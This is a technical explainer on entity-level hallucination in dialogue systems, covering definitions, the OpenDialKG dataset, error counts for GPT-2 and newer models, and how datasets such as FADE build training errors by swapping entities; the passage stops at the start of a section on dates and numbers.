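# Training and evaluating detectors of entity-level hallucination in dialogue systems

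## What is an entity-level hallucination in a dialogue?

An entity-level hallucination is a false or unsupported name, date, title or number in text that a language model has produced. The sentence around it may be fluent, on topic and otherwise correct, so readers easily miss it. Chatbots make these errors even when they are given the right facts along with the question. Since 2021, researchers have trained classifiers, called detectors, to find the faulty words. Early work focused on grounded dialogue, in which the system receives facts or documents that its reply should follow.

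Das, Saha and Srihari (2022) give an example in *Diving Deep into Modes of Fact Hallucinations in Dialogue Systems*. A user asks who directed *The Dark Knight* and which of the director's other films have nothing to do with Batman. The system has been given the facts that Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight* and that he is a film director. The correct reply gives Nolan as the director and adds that he also directed *Insomnia* and *Inception*. The faulty reply is identical except that it has "Steven Spielberg" instead of "Christopher Nolan", and this substitution causes all its errors. Spielberg is a real film director, so a user who did not know the answer would have little reason to doubt the reply. Words that pick out a particular person, place, work, organisation, date or number, as these names do, are called an entity mention.

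### Knowledge graphs and OpenDialKG

The two facts come from a knowledge graph, which stores entities as nodes and relations as labelled links between them. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (*The Dark Knight*, directed by, Christopher Nolan). The link runs one way, from the film to its director.

A large graph contains far more than one conversation needs, so researchers work with a k-hop subgraph, which contains everything reachable from a given entity in at most k links. Nolan is one link from *The Dark Knight*, and *Inception* is two links away, through Nolan. *Neural Path Hunter* (Dziri, Madotto and colleagues, 2021) counts a factual sentence as a hallucination when no valid path in the k-hop subgraph around the current topic supports it. Das and colleagues later extended the paper's definitions. The choice of k can change whether a sentence counts as a hallucination.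 With k = 1, *Inception* lies outside the subgraph around *The Dark Knight*, so even the correct reply mentions a film that the subgraph doesn't support. With k = 2, the same mention is supported, provided the graph records that Nolan directed *Inception*.

Both groups took their conversations from *OpenDialKG*, a dataset that Moon, Shah and colleagues (2019) built by pairing crowd workers in a chat. One worker opened the conversation about a given film, book, athlete, team or singer. The other saw a list of facts one or two links away from that topic, picked whichever seemed most natural, and wrote a reply around it. As new entities came up, new facts appeared on the list. The dataset has 15,673 dialogues with 91,209 turns, and nearly four-fifths of the dialogues are about films and books. The facts come from Freebase, a public knowledge graph, which Moon and colleagues cut down to its more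 prominent entities, leaving 1,190,658 triples over 100,813 entities and 1,358 relations.

OpenDialKG thus pairs replies with the facts meant to support them, which a detector needs for training. But workers were free to ignore the facts and simply chat, and Dziri and colleagues found that 54.8% of the responses contain extra entity mentions that neither the dialogue history nor the 1-hop subgraph supports. The graph-based definition counts these mentions as hallucinations, even though people wrote them and many are presumably true.

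### Faithfulness and factuality

A reply is faithful if it agrees with the knowledge supplied to the system, and factual if it agrees with real-world facts, whatever the system received. The Spielberg reply is neither. If the graph had wrongly listed Spielberg as the director, the same reply would have been faithful but not factual, and the correct answer, "Christopher Nolan", would have been unfaithful.

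*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives a starker example. A document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, the user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true, but *HalluLens* classes it as a hallucination because it contradicts the source. The paper separates hallucination from factuality because judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, which can be hard to find or controversial, whereas hallucination can be judged against the model's own input or training data. The remedies also differ, since declining to answer when unsure reduces a model's hallucinations but does not add to its knowledge.

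Researchers still define hallucination differently. A widely cited survey by Huang and colleagues counts both false statements and departures from the context as hallucinations, while *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reviews the competing definitions and favors separating the two. The detectors of Dziri and of Das test a reply against a graph, while Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, test it against the world, using labels from web searches. A detector that does well at one of these tasks may not do well at the other.

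### Extrinsic and intrinsic errors

An extrinsic error introduces an entity, such as Spielberg, that is not in the supplied knowledge. Dziri and colleagues define it formally as a reply containing a new span (a continuous stretch of text) that corresponds to no valid triple in the k-hop subgraph. An intrinsic error uses an entity from the supplied knowledge in a relation that the knowledge does not support. Das and colleagues give the example of a reply in which the United States of America directed *The Dark Knight*. The country appears in the graph near Nolan because he is a citizen of it, but no link makes it the director of a film. Das and colleagues also divide both types more finely, for instance by how closely the wrong entity resembles the right one.

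The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" come from research on summarisation. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called a hallucination intrinsic when a summary misrepresents material from the document, and extrinsic when it ignores the document altogether. Dziri and colleagues applied this distinction to graphs. Bang and colleagues have since defined the terms differently in *HalluLens*. There, an intrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the input, while an extrinsic one is inconsistent with the model's training data and is neither supported nor refuted by the input. The Spielberg reply contradicts a supplied fact, so it is extrinsic in the dialogue papers and intrinsic in *HalluLens*. Anyone comparing error rates across the two literatures has to check which definition each paper uses.

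### The detection task

A detector for grounded dialogue takes three inputs:

- the dialogue history D = (x₁, …, xₙ), where each xᵢ is one turn;
- the knowledge K = (t₁, …, tⱼ), a set of triples for the current turn;
- the response x, which is the next turn.

Utterance-level detection assigns one label to the whole of x, 1 if it contains a hallucination and 0 if it does not. Token-level detection assigns a label to each token, which is a word or word piece. If each word is one token, the correct utterance label for "Steven Spielberg was the director" is 1 and the correct token labels are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0.

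In principle, the token labels determine the utterance label, since an utterance counts as hallucinated if even one of its tokens is labeled 1. However, Das and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each task, and they report that the two classifiers' predictions conflict in a small percentage of cases.

Token labels also leave out some errors. After the swap, the sentence about *Insomnia* and *Inception* is false too because it now refers to Spielberg, although its words have not changed. In the example, only the name is labeled as faulty.

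### Precision, recall, F1 and AUC

Suppose a set of replies contains 100 entity mentions, 10 of them false, and a detector flags 12 mentions, 6 of which are false. Precision, the share of flags that are right, is 6/12, or 0.50. Recall, the share of false mentions that the detector flags, is 6/10, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / (0.50 + 0.60), or about 0.55, and it is low whenever either one is low.

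These three figures depend on the score at which the detector raises a flag, but AUC doesn't. AUC is the probability that the detector scores a random error above a random correct mention, and 0.5 is chance. If two errors score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct mentions score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the error scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is about 0.83.

When hallucinations are rare, a detector can rank them fairly well and still be wrong in most of its flags, so it can have a high AUC and a low F1. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, labelled 18,785 units of text in biographies written by ChatGPT, of which about 15% were hallucinated. They tested five scores that use a model's own uncertainty to detect hallucination. One reached its best F1, 0.26, with a recall of 1.0 and a precision of 0.15, which is what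 a detector gets by flagging everything. The strongest had an AUC of 0.78, but its best F1 was 0.48, at a precision of 0.38.

### Why researchers choose the entity as the unit

A label on a whole reply can show that something is wrong, but not where. Yeh and colleagues give the example "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", in which the date is right but the place is wrong. Labeling each entity instead of the whole sentence captures this difference. Jia, Fang and colleagues add in *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) that methods which compare whole sentences or paragraphs with the evidence tend to miss this kind of error, because one wrong name barely changes the overall meaning.

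The other possible unit of detection is the claim. Fact-checking systems such as FActScore rewrite a text as atomic facts, short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and FineDialFact does the same for dialogue. Obeso and colleagues object that rewriting loses the link to the original tokens, so a verdict on a claim can't be traced to particular words. The rewriting also has to wait until a sentence is finished, and one sentence may yield tens of claims that each need several searches. A name or a date has a clear beginning and end, and a detector can score it as soon as the model has written it, early enough to stop the reply.

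Errors are also concentrated in entities. In the biographies Yeh and colleagues studied, 30.9% of proper nouns and 36.2% of numbers fell within hallucinated units, compared with 11.7% of prepositions. Dziri and colleagues asked people to judge a dialogue system's replies and likewise concluded that wrong entities were the main source of hallucination.

### When every entity is real

Many false statements contain no false name. Dziri and colleagues construct one by swapping the book and its author in "Crescendo was written by Becca Fitzpatrick", which gives "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo". Both entities exist and appear in the supplied triple, but the stated relation between them is false. A token-level label has to mark some part of this sentence, but no part is clearly the right one, because either swapping the names back or changing "was written by" to "wrote" would correct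 it.

*A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization* (2026) treats such errors as a separate class, in which a system keeps the entities of its source but changes the relationships among them, for example by crediting an action to the wrong party. In *Halluverse-M^3*, Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish entity errors from relation errors. They write a statement as a relation r, entities e₁ to eₖ and attributes a, and compare it with a correct reference. It contains an entity error if r and a match but some entity differs, and a relation error if the entities match but r or a differs.

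By this test, the Spielberg reply is an entity error because changing one name restores the reference, even though Spielberg too is a real person in a false relation. An entity label therefore marks where the smallest repair is needed, which explains why it works well for the Spielberg reply but badly for *Crescendo*.

*QuCo-RAG* (2025) looks for signs of hallucination by checking whether two entities ever occur together in a model's training text. In an error analysis, about 59–68% of the hallucinations it missed had a wrong relation between entities that do occur together. This check is cruder than a trained detector, and the percentages are shares of the missed hallucinations, so they don't give the overall miss rate.

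Abdaljalil and colleagues found that relation errors were harder to identify than entity errors for all 14 language models they tested. The best model, GPT-4o, recognised 96.1% of entity errors and 86.7% of relation errors in English question answering, and 90.1% and 79.0% respectively in summaries of dialogues. The order of difficulty is more credible than these percentages, which overstate the models' ability. The models saw the correct text beside the altered text and only had to name the type of error, and GPT-4o had also inserted the errors.

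Replacing an unsupported entity with one from the source can still leave an error. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a system that makes such replacements in summaries. When it selected the wrong entity, it turned an extrinsic error into an intrinsic one.

Obeso and colleagues concede that many factual errors are relational, so they define "entity" loosely. They used a language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search to annotate the text. They told it to mark the shortest possible span and to accept an entity only if it was both real and correct in its sentence, which would catch the Spielberg error. When the error wasn't in a single name, the model sometimes marked a longer span, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The researchers kept these labels, which cover errors that a strict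 list of entity types would have missed. The median span is five tokens, and nine in ten have 13 or fewer.

Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it unclear what an entity is. Other datasets define the word differently. Jia and colleagues include noun phrases. Yeh and colleagues include any meaningful unit, such as "strategic thinking", and count neutral words such as "he" and "on" as correct entities. Abdaljalil and colleagues treat dates and quantities as attributes, so a wrong date is a relation error in their scheme but an entity error in most others. These choices affect the scores. Thousands of easy items like "on" can raise a detector's AUC without making it any better at catching a wrong name, so two results for "entity-level" detection are comparable only if their rules for counting entities match.

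## Which entity errors do chatbots make, and how often?

To build training data for a detector, researchers need to know which errors a dialogue system makes on its own. The groups led by Dziri and by Das both asked people to mark the errors in a chatbot's replies. Both used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so their error rates are out of date.

### A first count with GPT-2

Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on OpenDialKG, giving it the conversation so far, the supplied triples and the human reply, which it learned to predict word by word. They then generated replies with five settings of the decoding method, the rule that picks each next word from the probabilities the model assigns:

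- greedy decoding always takes the most probable word;
- beam search keeps several candidate sentences in play and returns the most probable one;
- nucleus sampling draws at random from the smallest set of words whose probabilities add up to a chosen value, here 0.5 or 0.9;
- top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable words, here 20.

Crowd workers judged 300 replies from each setting, 1,500 in all. They first had to score at least 80% on test questions. Three workers read each reply alongside the conversation, the supplied triples and the other facts one link from the topic, and the majority vote decided the judgment. The table gives the percentage of replies with each kind of hallucination.

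| Decoding | Extrinsic only | Intrinsic only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 17.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 21.3 |
| Beam search | 18.3 | 3.3 | 4.0 | 25.7 |
| Nucleus, 0.9 | 25.3 | 4.0 | 2.3 | 31.7 |
| Nucleus, 0.5 | 23.3 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 33.0 |
| Top-k, k = 20 | 28.3 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 40.3 |

Most of the errors involved information that was not in the supplied knowledge. In a conversation about Roald Dahl, GPT-2 was given a triple stating that he wrote *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*. It replied that he also wrote *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, both by H. G. Wells. Such errors could rarely be spotted from clumsy language, since the workers found at least 95% of the replies fluent under every setting.

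The gap in extrinsic errors between greedy decoding and top-k sampling is too large to be noise. The 90% confidence intervals are 17.7 ± 2.6 for greedy decoding and 28.3 ± 1.5 for top-k sampling. The intrinsic rates are much less certain, and the interval for greedy decoding, 2.0 ± 3.5, includes zero.

Dziri and colleagues also concluded that GPT-2 hallucinated more when fewer of its replies were generic, such as "I don't know about that". This pattern does not always hold, since nucleus sampling at 0.5 produced more hallucinations than beam search despite a slightly higher share of generic replies (7.0% against 6.3%).

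These rates measure faithfulness, so some of the statements they count may be true. GPT-2 may also have learned to mention unsupported entities from the human replies, many of which do so too.

### Eight types of error

Das and colleagues trained GPT-2 in the same way and took 200 replies from each of four settings, leaving out top-k sampling. They sorted the errors into eight types and used the conversation about *The Dark Knight* to explain them to their annotators. The correct reply is "Christopher Nolan was the director", and each type of error replaces Nolan with a different kind of entity. The last two columns give the percentage of replies with each type of error, as a range across the four settings and as an average.

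| Type | The wrong entity | Example | Range | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic soft | is outside the supplied graph but similar to the right one | Steven Spielberg | 8.8–15.5 | 12.5 |
| Extrinsic hard | is outside the graph and of the same kind, but dissimilar | Joe Biden | 3.5–9.8 | 6.4 |
| Extrinsic grouped | is outside the graph and of a different but related kind | Warner Bros. | 0.4–1.6 | 1.0 |
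| Intrinsic soft | is in the graph and closely related to the right one | *The Dark Knight* | 0.3–1.4 | 0.9 |
| Intrinsic hard | is in the graph but very different from the right one | United States of America | 0.2–2.0 | 1.0 |
| Intrinsic repetitive | is in the graph and came up earlier in the conversation | *Batman Begins* | 0.2–4.0 | 1.7 |
| History-corrupted extrinsic | is outside the graph and follows an error in an earlier turn | Warner Bros. | 1.1–3.3 | 2.5 |
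| History-corrupted intrinsic | is in the graph and follows an error in an earlier turn | *The Dark Knight* | 0.5–3.3 | 1.5 |

For the grouped type of error, Das and colleagues treat people, organisations and political or religious groups as related kinds of entity. They also group places with buildings, and products with works of art and laws.

The two history-corrupted types differ from the others only in the turns before the reply. In one example, an earlier turn in the original conversation correctly describes *The Dark Knight* as the sequel to *Batman Begins*. In the corrupted version, that turn describes *Spider-Man* as the sequel to *The Dark Knight Rises*, and the next reply is also wrong.

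Extrinsic-soft errors, in which the model names a plausible but wrong entity, were the most common type under every setting. They occurred in about 9% to 16% of replies and made up 40% to 52% of all errors. In other words, when GPT-2 got a director wrong, it was more likely to name another director than a politician or a film studio.

The counts for the rarer types are less reliable. The lowest figure in the table, 0.2%, would be less than half a reply out of 200, so the percentages can't be simple counts of replies. Das and colleagues call intrinsic hard the least common type, but intrinsic soft is slightly rarer in their own averages. The types also overlap. Their example of an intrinsic soft error is *The Dark Knight*, but the user had just mentioned that film, so the error also fits the definition of intrinsic repetitive. Whether a wrong name is "similar" to the right one is also a matter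 of degree.

### How far the annotators agreed

Two workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, judged each reply for Das and colleagues, and a graduate student in computer science checked their work. The workers could mark up to three faulty phrases and had to choose an error type for each. Even workers with high approval ratings made mistakes in the early rounds. The researchers sent feedback to anyone who gave the same answer ten times in a row, and they rejected 21% of the completed tasks for poor quality.

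Both groups measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Dziri and colleagues report 0.72, and Das and colleagues report 0.74. The second figure excludes rejected work, so it overstates how well an unfiltered crowd would agree.

The two studies' totals are close. Das and colleagues found errors in 21.1% of replies with greedy decoding and 31.6% with nucleus sampling at 0.9, almost the same as the earlier figures. The totals for beam search (20.6%) and nucleus sampling at 0.5 (36.9%) differ from the earlier ones by four or five points. Both groups found more errors at 0.5 than at 0.9, which is odd, because the lower value restricts the model to more probable words. Both used the same model and conversations, so their agreement suggests that the counts are repeatable, but it is weak evidence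 about other chatbots.

### Rates for models of late 2025

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured hallucination in much stronger models, released between August and December 2025. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Many call for specific names, such as one that asks for five libraries in the programming language Scala that do a particular job. After each answer, a second language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, until the conversation has three turns.

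Every question comes with an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim within the text. A judge, itself built on a language model, then checks the answer in four steps:

1. It extracts single claims together with their citations.
2. It searches the web for the cited source and decides after each search whether it needs more evidence, up to five rounds.
3. It opens the pages it has found, including PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages.
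4. It decides whether the source exists as cited, and whether the source fully supports the claim.

A claim counts as hallucinated if it fails either part of the last step. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues sampled 100 conversations in each of the three citation-based domains and five claims from each answer. For coding, where models rarely cite anything, the judge looks for packages, functions and arguments that don't exist, and counts the whole response as hallucinated if it finds even one.

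Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest hallucination rate, averaging 30.2% over the four domains. Without search, its rate was 60.0%. Search also lowered the rate for GPT-5.2 in "thinking" mode, from 53.8% to 38.2%. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model tested, had a rate of 85.1%. These averages mix rates per claim with rates per coding response, but that matters little for Claude Opus 4.5 with search, whose rate was between 29% and 33% in every domain.

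Fan and colleagues compared the judge with two postgraduate students on more than 120 claims from research answers. The judge matched the students' consensus 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other 93.5% of the time on the first question and 92.5% on the second.

Hallucination rates rose in later turns for law, research and medicine. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes, much like the history-corrupted errors in GPT-2's replies. But only about 4 to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later, so copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. Rates fell in coding, where conversations tend to start with a broad request and narrow to a small fix, which leaves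 less room for invention.

Decoding affected the hallucination rate far less than it had for GPT-2. Fan and colleagues varied the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was 60.0% at temperature 0, where it nearly always picks the most probable word, and 59.6% at temperature 1. The rate for GLM-4.7, the other model they tested this way, stayed within half a percentage point of 77%.

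### Why a claim rate is not an entity rate

HalluHard's 30% isn't directly comparable with GPT-2's 21 to 40%, so the similar figures don't show that nothing has improved. HalluHard's questions are difficult by design, whereas GPT-2 was chatting about films and books and was given the relevant facts. The GPT-2 figures are also shares of replies, while the newer figures, outside coding, are shares of cited claims.

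Neither unit is an entity mention. Suppose a model makes one claim that contains five names and dates, and one of the dates is wrong. The error rate is 100% per claim but 20% per entity mention. A claim can also be false even if every entity in it is correct. In one example from Fan and colleagues, a model cites a real paper about *SimpleQA*, a set of short factual questions, and describes the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper emphasises that the answers should not change over time. The citation and names are correct, so a detector that looks only for false entities would miss the error.

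Other failures in the benchmark are plainly entity errors. In legal answers, for example, the benchmark's judge rejects a reference if the year, court or page number is wrong. The published rates do not separate these errors from other failures, so they do not show what share of names, dates and numbers current models get wrong.

Newer models may hallucinate less, though the evidence is thin. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2% on an internal test, against 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the company changed the figures to 2% and 9.4% later that day and had restored the original ones by the next evening. Either pair of figures would be a large improvement. But two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that OpenAI's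 technical documentation has "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. Nobody can compare these rates with the others without knowing what counted as one hallucination.

### Why training data ages

A dataset that copies one model's errors also copies that model's mix of error types. Das and colleagues deliberately matched the proportions in one of their datasets to the averages in the table above. But even for a single model, GPT-2, the mix depended on the decoding setting. Intrinsic repetitive errors rose from 0.2% of replies with greedy decoding to 4.0% with nucleus sampling at 0.5, while intrinsic soft errors fell from 1.2% to 0.3%.

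Web search changes which errors newer models make. On research questions, Opus 4.5 without search gave a bad reference in 38.6% of its claims and hallucinated in 84.0% overall, so about 46% of its hallucinated claims had a bad reference. With search, the two rates fell to 7.0% and 29.6%, and the share of hallucinated claims with a bad reference fell to about 24%. The remaining errors were mostly claims that a real, correctly cited source did not support. A detector trained mainly on invented references would have had few examples of these errors in its training data.

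The subjects that models get wrong also matter. Fan and colleagues asked several models 350 short questions, some about obscure but real things, such as the dimensions of a painting in a local gallery, and some about things the researchers had invented. The models declined to answer more often when the artworks and papers were invented, and gave false answers more often when they were real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items appear in the training data just enough to make a guess worthwhile. OpenDialKG, by contrast, uses a graph that was cut down to prominent entities, so training a detector on errors about well-known films may prepare it poorly for finding errors about little-known papers.

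As a chatbot makes fewer errors, a detector's flags become less reliable, even if the detector stays the same. Suppose a detector catches 80% of faulty replies and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. If 40% of replies are faulty, as with GPT-2 under top-k sampling, 91% of its flags are correct, but if only 4% are faulty, that share drops to 40%.

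## How are false entities swapped into dialogues?

Training a classifier takes thousands of labelled errors, and the annotators who read GPT-2's replies found only a few hundred. The easiest way to get more is perturbation, in which researchers deliberately make a correct reply faulty. They know which words they changed, so nobody has to label the result. Errors made this way are called synthetic, as opposed to the natural errors that a model makes in its own replies.

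The method comes from research on summarisation. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) used it in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* to train FactCC, a model that checks whether a summary agrees with its source. They had noticed that summarisers mostly got names, numbers and pronouns wrong, so they imitated those errors. They took sentences from news articles, found the names and numbers with spaCy, and replaced one with another from the same article. In one example, "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" became "Charlton coach Bordeaux". A place could replace a person because they treated people, places and institutions as a single group. *CLIFF* (2021) matched types more closely, for instance replacing Flintshire with Bettisfield, another place in the same article.

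Researchers still use such rules. *PlainQAFact* (2025) tests ways of checking medical summaries written for lay readers. In some of the test summaries, terms from a medical knowledge base replace the correct ones.

### The Neural Path Hunter recipe

OpenDialKG has no labels for hallucinated words, so Dziri and colleagues made errors out of its human-written replies. They used two kinds of swap:

- For an extrinsic error, they replaced each entity mention in the reply with another entity of the same type, such as a person for a person. The new entity could not occur in the k-hop subgraph or in the dialogue history.
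- For an intrinsic error, they exchanged the subject and object of a triple within the reply, as in the sentence about *Crescendo* and Becca Fitzpatrick.

The extrinsic swap produced 60% of the corrupted replies and the intrinsic swap produced 40%, and no reply received both. This gives the classifier a much larger share of intrinsic examples than occurs in practice. In GPT-2's own replies under greedy decoding, purely extrinsic errors outnumbered purely intrinsic ones by almost nine to one.

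Both swaps can leave clues that a classifier could use without consulting the knowledge graph. It could reject "Becca Fitzpatrick was written by Crescendo" simply because a book cannot write a person. The extrinsic method, as described, replaces every mention in a reply, so no reply mixes wrong and correct names. The Spielberg reply, by contrast, has one wrong name and two correct titles.

Swapping the subject and object may also leave a statement true, as with "Joel Coen is the brother of Ethan Coen." Dziri and colleagues note that "written by" does not work in both directions, but they don't describe a step for filtering out relations that do.

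### FADE: swapping in an entity from outside

Das and colleagues thought these two swaps might miss the subtler errors of a real chatbot, so they devised a way to produce each of their eight types of hallucination. They named the resulting dataset FADE (Factual Dialogue Hallucination Detection Dataset).

The extrinsic recipes rely on BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. BM25 adds up a score over the words that a query and a document have in common. A word adds more if it is frequent in the document and rare in the whole collection, and the formula corrects for the document's length. Das and colleagues proceeded as follows:

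1. They used spaCy to find the type of every entity in OpenDialKG.
2. They wrote out each entity's triples as text and joined them into one document. Nolan's would include "The Dark Knight directed by Christopher Nolan".
3. They put the documents into search indexes, one for each type.
4. To replace an entity, they turned its triples into queries and averaged the scores that each document received.
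5. For a soft error they took the entity with the highest score, and for a hard error the one with the lowest. For a grouped error they searched the index of a related type, picked at random, and again took the highest score.
6. They rejected a candidate if it was the original entity, if it had come up in the conversation, or if it lay in the original entity's 1-hop subgraph. They then tried the next best.

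If Nolan is the original entity, Spielberg should score well, because both men's documents mention many films and often use the words "directed by". Joe Biden's document shares few of those words, so he is a candidate for a hard error.

Parts of the description seem inconsistent. Das and colleagues say they formed three queries per triple by permuting its subject, relation and object. But BM25 treats a text as an unordered bag of words, as Bruch, Gai and Ingber (2022) explain in *An Analysis of Fusion Functions for Hybrid Retrieval*, so three orderings of the same words would get identical scores. Perhaps each query contained only one part of the triple, which would fit the subscripts in their formula. They also report that a soft swap sometimes replaces a film with its director. Their rules should prevent this, both because a film and a person have different types and because the film and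 its director are one link apart.

BM25 was tuned on 50 hand-labelled examples, all about people, although much of OpenDialKG is about films and books. The best setting for the length correction was 0.9, the highest value tried, so a higher one may work better.

### FADE: swapping in an entity from the graph

For an intrinsic error, the wrong entity must come from the original entity's 1-hop subgraph. Das and colleagues scored each triple in that subgraph by its similarity to the original triple. They chose the highest-scoring triple for a soft error and the lowest-scoring one for a hard error, then inserted the chosen triple's subject or object into the reply. For repetitive errors, they used only entities already mentioned in the conversation, which they excluded for all other errors. This rule separates soft errors from repetitive ones, which the definitions given to the annotators did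 not do.

The recipe does not require the types to match, so a film or a country can take the place of a person.

The similarity score has two parts. One is BM25. The other compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a phrase, here taken from GPT-2. For an original triple with subject s, relation r and object o, the query vector is

**q** = ε/(p(s) + ε) · **v**ₛ + ε/(p(r) + ε) · **v**ᵣ + ε/(p(o) + ε) · **v**ₒ

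Here **v**ₛ, **v**ᵣ and **v**ₒ are the embeddings of the three parts, p(x) is the relative frequency of the term x, and ε is a small constant, which Das and colleagues set to 0.0002. Each fraction is a weight that shrinks as its term becomes more common. A term with a frequency of 0.0002 gets a weight of 0.5, and one with a frequency of 0.0018 gets 0.1.

Each candidate triple t has a vector **n** of the same form, except that the weight of its relation r is ε/(f(r) + ε), where f(r) reflects how common the relation is within the subgraph. Das and colleagues describe f(r) as the relation's rarity, but they also say that common relations count for less, and the formula has that effect only if f(r) rises with frequency.

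The final score is

Score(Q, t) = β · cos(**q**, **n**) + (1 − β) · BM25(Q, t)

where Q is the original triple, which serves as the search query, and cos(**q**, **n**) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way. The constant β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each part.

Suppose the original triple is (*The Dark Knight*, directed by, Christopher Nolan) and β is 0.5. The cosine and BM25 values in this table are invented.

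| Candidate triple | Cosine | BM25 | Score | Score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (*Interstellar*, directed by, Christopher Nolan) | 0.90 | 4.0 | 2.45 | 0.80 |
| (*The Dark Knight Rises*, written by, Christopher Nolan) | 0.55 | 6.0 | 3.28 | 0.75 |
| (Christopher Nolan, country of nationality, United States of America) | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

The score for *Interstellar* is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 4.0 = 2.45. *The Dark Knight Rises* scores highest, so the soft error reads "The Dark Knight Rises was the director". The hard error makes the United States of America the director.

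### Two scores on different scales

A β of 0.5 seems to give both parts equal weight, but in the example BM25 decides the order almost alone. A cosine cannot exceed 1, whereas BM25 has no fixed upper limit and tends to grow with the number of words in the query. For this reason, Bruch and colleagues note, researchers who combine such scores often rescale them first, using

(score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

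where the lowest and highest scores are those among the candidates for the same query. The last column of the table applies this formula to both parts before combining them, and *Interstellar* now comes first. Without rescaling, β would have to be above 0.85 to put *Interstellar* first, and Das and colleagues tried only values from 0.1 to 0.7.

Their paper does not mention rescaling or give the β they chose. If they combined the raw scores, the embeddings may have had little influence, and "similar" would mostly mean "described in the same words". Even that match may be rough because, according to PyPI's *Various BM25 algorithms for document ranking*, the Python library they used leaves steps such as lowercasing to the user.

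The score separated close relations from distant ones as intended, whichever of its parts was responsible. The most common relations in the soft set include "written by", "starred actors" and "release year", while those in the hard set include "country of origin" and "country of nationality".

### Sizes and mixtures

Das and colleagues applied each swapping method to the same 77,430 items from OpenDialKG. For the two history-corrupted sets, they also swapped entities in earlier turns.

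| Set | Perturbed replies | Unchanged replies | Replies with several swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic soft | 12,752 | 64,634 | 558 |
| Extrinsic hard | 8,540 | 68,872 | 8,254 |
| Extrinsic grouped | 22,858 | 54,542 | 11,296 |
| History-corrupted extrinsic | 8,534 | 68,878 | 8,247 |
| Intrinsic soft | 18,560 | 58,558 | 5 |
| Intrinsic hard | 18,605 | 58,534 | 6 |
| Intrinsic repetitive | 9,712 | 67,560 | 0 |
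| History-corrupted intrinsic | 18,597 | 58,542 | 6 |

Most replies stayed unchanged because many entities have no valid path in the graph. Dziri and colleagues also started from 77,430 turns and found that only 29,222 (38%) had a graph path. The two counts for each set add up to slightly less than 77,430, and the paper does not explain the difference.

The last column shows that about 97% of the perturbed replies in the extrinsic-hard set contain several swaps, compared with 4% in the extrinsic-soft set. (The paper's table heading puts the threshold at more than two swaps, while the text refers to multiple swaps.) A classifier that judges whole replies has more chances to detect an error in the hard set, so a higher score there may reflect the number of wrong names as much as how dissimilar they are.

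Real chatbots make all of these errors, so Das and colleagues also built four mixtures by sampling at random from the eight sets. The table shows the percentage of each type in each mixture.

| Type | Observed | Balanced | Extrinsic+ | Intrinsic+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic soft | 12.5 | 6.25 | 12.5 | 6.25 |
| Extrinsic hard | 6.4 | 6.25 | 9.375 | 6.25 |
| Extrinsic grouped | 1.0 | 6.25 | 9.375 | 6.25 |
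| Intrinsic soft | 0.9 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 9.375 |
| Intrinsic hard | 1.0 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 9.375 |
| Intrinsic repetitive | 1.7 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 9.375 |
| History-corrupted extrinsic | 2.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| History-corrupted intrinsic | 1.5 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| No hallucination | 72.5 | 50 | 37.5 | 40.625 |

The name "observed" can mislead, because this mixture has the proportions of GPT-2's natural errors but its errors are swaps in human replies. Extrinsic+ has more extrinsic errors than the balanced mixture and more faulty replies overall (62.5% against 50%), so if a classifier trained on Extrinsic+ does better, either difference could be the cause.

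All eight sets start from the same conversations, so one reply can appear in a mixture several times, with different swaps or with none. Das and colleagues do not say whether they kept all versions of a reply together when they split the data into training and test sets.

### Dates and numbers

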